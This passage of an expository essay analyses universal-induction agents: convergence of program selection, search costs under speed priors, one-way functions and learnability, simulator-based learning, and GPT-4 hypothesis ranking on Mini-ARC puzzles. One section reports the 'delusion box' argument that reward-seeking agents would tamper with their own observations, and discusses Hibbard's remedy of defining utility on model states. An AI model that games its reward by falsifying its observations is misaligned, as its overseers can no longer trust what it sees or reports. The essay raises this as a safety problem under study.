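The theory covers only long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to emerge. Under the scheme above, program number 10 receives a total of 0.5 only after about 5 × 10^22 rounds. Until then it can't outbid a program that reliably earns 0.5, even if its own advice is better. If the allowance instead shrinks with the square root of n, program 10 waits only about 800 rounds, but the agent may overestimate its rewards by more. After a million rounds, the limit on the average overestimate is about 0.003, compared with about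 0.00002 under the original scheme. The agent also considers only the reward for the current decision, so it won't accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

### What a single model is good for

An agent that selects one program has a single description of its environment that a person can read and examine, which neither the auction nor the mixture provides. Hibbard used this description to address the problem that an agent that maximizes an observed reward may learn to tamper with its own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this problem with an imaginary "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with whatever it likes. They argued that most types of agent they considered, including those that seek rewards, would choose to use it.

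Hibbard proposed defining the agent's utility function, which measures how good an outcome is, on the internal states of its model instead. People do something similar. When Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are happy there, not whether they look happy on a screen. An agent that values the state of the dogs in its model gains nothing from a false picture of them.

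The utility of a history is the average utility of the states the model might be in, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent uses the two-state program, and its designer gives a utility of 1 to the second state and 0 to the starting state. After the agent does a and sees a 1, the earlier calculation gives 0.3 for the starting state and 0.5 for the second. The second state therefore has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which is also the utility of the history.

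With a mixture, the designer would have to do this for every program with significant weight. The programs' internal states have no common meaning, so one may contain a variable for the dogs' location while another spreads the same information over a hundred variables. Hibbard expects designers to write specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of the things that matter, which the agent then matches to parts of the model it has learned. Even with a single model, the match may fail, and the agent has to repeat the matching whenever it selects a different program.

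## How much computation the finite search needs

A search that always ends can still take too long to be useful. In the worked example, the time-charged search needed at most 32,768 steps for a history of only eight observations. Whether the search is practical depends on how fast the number of steps grows as the history gets longer.

### The cost of selecting one program

At first the agent's only incumbent is the lookup table. On the invented machine from the example, a table for n observations is n + 4 bits long and runs in n steps, so its total is n + 4 + log₂ n bits. Under the stopping rule, all the candidates together get at most 2 to the power of this total:

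2^(n + 4 + log₂ n) = 16 × n × 2^n steps

For n = 8 this is 32,768. Another language would replace the 16 with a different constant. An agent that counts every string as a program, instead of using a prefix-free set, has to multiply the bound by the number of program lengths, which is roughly n. In each case the cost is 2^n times a polynomial in n, so every further observation slightly more than doubles it. On a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, the search takes at most this long:

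| Observations | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 × 10^14 | Under a millisecond |
| 60 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 49 years |
| 100 | 2 × 10^33 | 64 million years |

A hundred yes-or-no observations is very little data. A single frame from a car's camera contains millions of bits.

The search takes much less computation if a short, fast program explains the history. Suppose a 20-bit program prints 1,000 observations in 1,000 steps, for a total of about 30 bits. With the schedule of phases described earlier, the first k phases take (k − 1) × 2^(k+1) + 2 steps. The agent has found the program and ruled out all competing programs by the end of phase 30, after about 62 billion steps. The number of steps depends on the best program's total, however long the history is.

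Noise removes most of this advantage. Take the earlier history of 1,000 observations, of which 800 are 1s, and suppose the memoryless program is 20 bits long and runs in 1,000 steps. It also finishes by phase 30, but a fit penalty of 722 bits brings its total to about 752 bits. The agent could therefore need up to 2^752 steps, or about 10^226, to rule out a better program. A single 10-bit program that loops without printing anything would run for 2^742 of those steps before the agent could drop it.

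The agent may find the right program in a fraction of a second but never be able to confirm that it is the best. After phase 30, it knows only that any better program's length and time penalty add up to more than 30 bits.

### The cost of averaging

An agent that averages over programs must show that the ones it hasn't finished running can't change the sum much, which is harder than showing that none of them can rank first.

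Filan and colleagues worked out how many steps it takes to estimate both speed priors by running the phases in order and adding up the weights of the programs that print the history. After k phases, the programs not yet found can add at most 2^(-k) to S_Fast. The lookup table guarantees the history a weight of at least about 2^(-2n), divided by a polynomial, under S_Fast, because program length counts twice. To get within 1 percent of the true value, the agent therefore needs about 2n phases plus a few more, which take about 2^(2n) steps times a polynomial. The number of steps is exponential in n, as it is for selection, but with twice the exponent.

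The same method works much less well for S_Kt. Programs that run for more than 2^k steps still add less than 2^(-k), but the bound for programs longer than k bits is much weaker. Before dividing by running time, the weights of those that print the history sum to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. Each needs more than k steps to read its own code, so dividing by running time reduces the sum to at most 1/k, which falls very slowly as k grows. S_Kt may give the history a weight of only about 2^(-n), so the agent needs on the order of 2^n phases. The last phase takes more than 2^(2^n) steps, so the search time is doubly exponential in n.

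For 40 observations and an error of 1 percent, S_Fast takes about 100 phases and 2.5 × 10^32 steps, or 8 million years on the computer above. Selection with the same schedule needs at most 50 phases, which take about a tenth of a second. S_Kt would need more than 10^17 phases.

These figures are for one method, and a faster one may exist. The only lower limit Filan and colleagues could prove is that polynomial time isn't enough for either prior, which leaves a wide gap below their upper limits.

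The proof of that lower limit applies Putnam's recipe to the speed priors. If a program could compute S_Kt to within 1 percent in polynomial time, then the recipe, which always prints the bit to which the program assigns the lower probability, would also run in polynomial time. On a sequence generated that quickly, S_Kt makes at most on the order of log n errors in n predictions. The approximation must do about as well, because it gives every history at least 99 percent of the weight that S_Kt does. But the recipe makes the approximation wrong at every step, and for large n, n errors exceed any fixed multiple of log n, so the program can't exist. Much the same argument applies to S_Fast, which makes similarly few errors on such sequences.

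### Histories that are cheap to compute

The lower limit means only that some histories take a lot of computation. If a program of fixed length prints the history in polynomial time, S_Fast gives the history a fairly large weight, and the agent can stop after far fewer phases. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Fast then takes only polynomial time to compute. For the 20-bit program that prints 1,000 observations in 1,000 steps, the history's weight is at least about 2^(-50), so the agent needs about 57 phases and 1.6 × 10^19 steps, or 16 seconds, to reach an accuracy of 1 percent.

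A probabilistic prediction requires the weights of both possible continuations. The wrong one also has a reasonably short program, which runs the correct program for n observations, stops it and prints the other bit. Storing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, and because S_Fast counts length twice, this divides the weight by n⁴. For 1,000 observations that is a factor of a trillion, which increases the search time from 16 seconds to about half a million years. The search time is still polynomial in n, but it is far too long to be practical. An agent that only has to name the more likely bit can avoid most of this work, because it can stop once the weight it hasn't yet counted is too small to change which bit is more likely.

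S_Kt takes a lot of computation even here. With the same 20-bit program, the method needs about 210 billion phases, and in general the computation grows exponentially with the program's running time. So S_Kt, which has the better guarantee for random sources, is harder to compute than S_Fast. S_Fast takes little computation only when the history has almost no noise, because every random observation lowers the history's weight and increases the computation needed.

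### Could a cleverer search avoid the enumeration?

All these methods run candidate programs without using the history to choose them. An algorithm that examined the history and worked out a short program directly might be much faster. Complexity theory has a precise version of this problem, which Goldberg and colleagues call MINKT (minimum time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity) in their October 2026 survey. The task is to decide, given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps.

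A computer can quickly check a proposed program, so MINKT is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Researchers believe that MINKT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but they don't know whether it is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. MINKT is also only the problem of deciding whether a short program exists. An agent needs the program itself, and a fast algorithm for MINKT wouldn't automatically find one.

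The corresponding question for Kt complexity is still open, but Igor Oliveira, one of the survey's authors, proved in 2019 that polynomial time is too little for a close relative of Kt. In that version programs may flip coins, and a program counts if it prints x with probability at least 2/3. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a fast randomized algorithm could calculate this complexity.
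2. It could tell patterned strings from patternless ones, and known techniques would turn it into a fast learner for every function that a small logic circuit can compute.
3. An earlier theorem says that if such a learner exists, some problem solvable in randomized exponential time has no small circuits.
4. But every problem of that kind reduces to calculating the complexity, which step 1 assumed to be easy, so it would have small circuits after all.

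This rules out a fast algorithm that works on every string. It doesn't establish how often hard strings occur, so an agent's own history might still be an easy case.

### One-way functions

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that hope. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, since no known method for ordinary computers factors the product efficiently. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although much of modern cryptography depends on them.

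Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. The generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose an agent's observations come from a generator with 1,000 bits of code and a secret 256-bit seed. A short, fast program then generates the history, and a mixture of programs weighted by length would make at most about 1,256 errors, no matter how many observations followed.

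An efficient learner can't come close to this. If it predicted the next bit correctly 51 percent of the time, it could be used to distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which every learner predicts correctly only half the time. The history contains enough information to identify the program, but finding the program takes too much computation. Trying every seed would mean running the generator 2^256 times.

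Goldberg and colleagues describe five goals for a general learner. Even the weakest, predicting slightly better than chance on average over randomly chosen targets, is computationally infeasible if one-way functions exist. Letting an agent choose its actions doesn't help, because one-way functions also yield keyed functions whose outputs look random even to an observer who chooses every input. The agent still couldn't predict the next output from its experiments.

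The same functions also rule out a fast algorithm for MINKT. A generator's output has a short, fast program and a truly random string almost never does, so a fast algorithm for MINKT could be used to tell them apart, which would break the generator.

This is consistent with the success of machine learning in practice, because the five goals require a learner to handle anything a small circuit can compute. Learners for narrower classes can be efficient without any unproven assumption. In 2016, Carmosino and colleagues found one for circuits with a fixed number of layers that can also count modulo a prime number. It takes only slightly more than polynomial time, provided the learner chooses its own inputs. The environments people care about may well be more like these circuits than like a cipher, but no one has proved this.

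### If one-way functions don't exist

It is natural to ask how much would become learnable if every candidate one-way function turned out to be easy to invert. The answer depends on a quantity called computational depth. Let q^t(x) be −log₂ of the probability that a universal machine prints x when it runs on random bits for t steps. The depth of x is then

q^t(x) − K(x)

This is roughly the number of bits that a description of x could save if it had unlimited time. Suppose t is a million steps. Ignoring small constants, four histories of 10,000 observations might compare as follows:

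| History | q^t(x) | K(x) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Fair coin flips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Output of the generator above | 1,256 | 1,256 | 0 |
| Output of a 200-bit program that needs 2^100 steps, with no faster short program | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

A history is deep if it has a pattern that only a very long computation can reveal. Simple histories and random histories are both shallow. The generator's output is also shallow, so depth measures a different difficulty from the one that cryptography creates.

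Universal extrapolation predicts how a history will continue by sampling from the time-limited mixture. This requires inverting the function that maps random input bits to the machine's output. Given the observed history, the inverter returns a nearly random choice among the inputs that would have produced it, and running the machine on that input gives the continuation. In effect, the agent draws one program at random, in proportion to its current weight, without listing the others. Repeated draws approximate the mixture's prediction.

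According to Goldberg and colleagues, the running time is polynomial in the number of bits to predict, the time limit t, the inverse of the permitted error, and 2^depth. The factor 2^depth arises because an inverter is guaranteed to work only on most outputs. Suppose it fails on a set of histories that together have probability one in a million. A computer with unlimited time could list that set and describe each history by its place on the list, which saves about 20 bits. So the inverter fails only on histories with a depth of about 20 or more. To cover deeper histories, the agent needs a more reliable inverter, which takes longer. For the last history in the table, 2^depth has 2,951 digits.

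But deep histories should be rare. By the slow growth law, an efficient randomized process is very unlikely to raise depth by more than a logarithmic amount, so a fast source with a shallow description will almost certainly produce shallow output. This leads to a theorem that if there are no one-way functions, not even ones that are secure only at infinitely many input lengths, a polynomial-time learner can imitate every efficient source whose description has logarithmic depth. The learner uses independent samples from the source to construct a program that produces new samples with nearly the right probabilities.

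The theorem doesn't cover sources with deep descriptions, where a fast program might contain, say, a thousand bits that took an enormous computation to find. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima handled these in 2026 under a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-limited program lengths. Their method divides the history into blocks. Programs can read the older blocks without counting them toward their own length, and the agent extrapolates only from the most recent stretch. The depths of the blocks, each measured given the ones before it, add up to little more than the depth of the whole history. If a source with a depth of 1,000 produces 1,000 blocks, each block adds about one bit of depth on average, plus a logarithmic term, so most predictions take little computation.

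Time limits increase the amount of data needed. Suppose the predicted probabilities must be within 0.1 of the truth at 90 percent of the steps. Without time limits, the classical analysis requires about 1,000 observations per bit of the source's program, ignoring constants. The general time-limited theorem requires about 10^11. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

The assumption behind both results is probably false, and the survey calls it seemingly implausible. The results still show how much of the difficulty comes from cryptography. No efficient general learner can exist if one-way functions do, but without them a fast learner can handle nearly anything that arises from a simple, fast process.

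### Learning with a simulator

An agent may not need to predict everything it sees. To predict whether a river will flood tomorrow, for example, it can treat the weather as given and learn only the rule that connects rainfall to floods. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem and gives a guarantee that holds even if one-way functions exist.

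In each of T rounds the learner sees a data point, predicts its label, 0 or 1, and then learns the true label. Its regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best rule in some fixed class. Voitovych and colleagues proved that a single algorithm has regret that becomes a vanishing fraction of T, whatever process generates the data points, under these assumptions:

- Some program can generate the data points in polynomial time, with the polynomial known in advance. The points may depend on one another in any way, and the learner doesn't need to know the program.
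- One rule, fixed before the data points are drawn, determines all the labels, and it belongs to the class.
- The class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. "Flood if rainfall exceeds a certain level" has dimension 1, since no such rule labels a wet day 0 and a drier day 1.
- The learner can call a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits any given set of labeled examples, if there is one.

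The algorithm uses a time-bounded universal distribution as a simulator. Computing the probability that this distribution gives to a history requires summing over exponentially many possible inputs. Drawing a sample is easy because it only requires running the universal machine on random bits for a limited time and reading the output. Voitovych and colleagues showed that the learner needs only samples. It never estimates the probability of its history or finds the program that produced it.

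The theorem doesn't break any cryptography, because the running time grows like T^d, where d is the VC dimension. A family of keyed pseudorandom functions needs longer keys to stay secure as the inputs grow, and its VC dimension grows too, so the theorem doesn't give a polynomial-time attack.

The guarantee may also take extremely long to become useful. With N simulated histories, the main term in the limit on errors is, apart from a constant factor,

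T × D / log₂(1 + N/T)

Here D measures, in bits, how badly the simulator matches the real process. For the universal simulator, D is roughly proportional to the length of the shortest fast program that generates the data. If D is 100 and the learner draws T² histories, this term is about 100 × T/log₂ T. That exceeds T until T reaches 2^100, so for smaller T the theorem does not rule out an error in every round. Voitovych and colleagues proved that this tradeoff between samples and simulator quality is essentially the best possible.

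A learner would do far better with a simulator that can continue a given history, instead of only producing new ones from the start. The limit on its errors is then about √(d × T × (1 + D)). For d = 1, D = 100 and a million rounds, that is around 10,000 errors, or 1 percent. The learner can also compete with the best rule in the class when no rule fits all the labels, which is impossible in general with a simulator that can only start from the beginning. But continuing a history is the task of universal extrapolation, and it is hard for the universal simulator if one-way functions exist. It is easy for some particular processes, such as linear dynamical systems, where each state is a fixed matrix times the previous one plus random noise. Working with such processes seems more promising to me, since a designer often knows something about the physics of the environment.

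### Proposing candidates instead of enumerating them

People look for an explanation by thinking of a few plausible ones and testing them. An agent can do the same with any source of good guesses, and it may find in seconds a program that a search by phases would take centuries to reach. Guessing does not reduce the computation needed to confirm that a program is the best. If the guess has a total of 100 bits, ruling out every rival by exhaustive search still takes around 2^100 steps.

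In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate guesses for Mini-ARC, a set of visual puzzles on grids of 5 by 5 colored cells. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than today's, read a description of the objects in the example grids and proposed transformations in ordinary English.

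Each hypothesis's score was its simplicity multiplied by its accuracy. Accuracy was the fraction of cells it got right in the examples. Simplicity fell linearly with the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), from 1 for the shortest hypothesis to about 0 for the longest. The predicted grid combined the hypotheses through a vote on each cell's color, weighted in proportion to their scores. The comparison method, Bayesian model averaging, gave all the hypotheses equal prior weight and counted only how well they fit.

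| Puzzle | Hypotheses | Cells correct, ranked by brevity and fit | Cells correct, ranked by fit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate columns shift up and down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Objects move to the center | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternate columns again, with more hypotheses | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The brevity score is ahead by four of 25 cells in the first row and behind by one in the last, but three tests give almost no evidence about which ranking is better. Barber and colleagues put more weight on confidence. Ranking by fit alone often gave a color a probability of 0.8 or more even where the hypotheses conflicted, while the brevity score stayed closer to 0.5 or 0.6. Such caution is useful when all the hypotheses are flawed, but in the second puzzle it only made correct answers less certain.

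The brevity score is also only a rough approximation of the length prior. It falls linearly with length, while the prior halves with every bit, so a short hypothesis can keep a high weight despite a poor fit. In the second puzzle, the brevity score gave a weight of 0.183 to the hypothesis that the shape rotates, slightly more than it gave to the hypothesis that objects move toward the center and keep their shape and color. Ranking by fit alone gave the rotation hypothesis only 0.033. The length of an English sentence is a poor guide to the length of a program, since "move toward the center" leaves out details that a program would have to specify.

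The experiment compared two kinds of averaging, so it doesn't show how the single best hypothesis would have done. It does show that when an agent stops enumerating hypotheses, the difficulty shifts to proposing the right one. GPT-4 never fully captured the rule about alternate columns, whether it proposed six hypotheses or twenty, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring scheme can recover a rule missing from the list.
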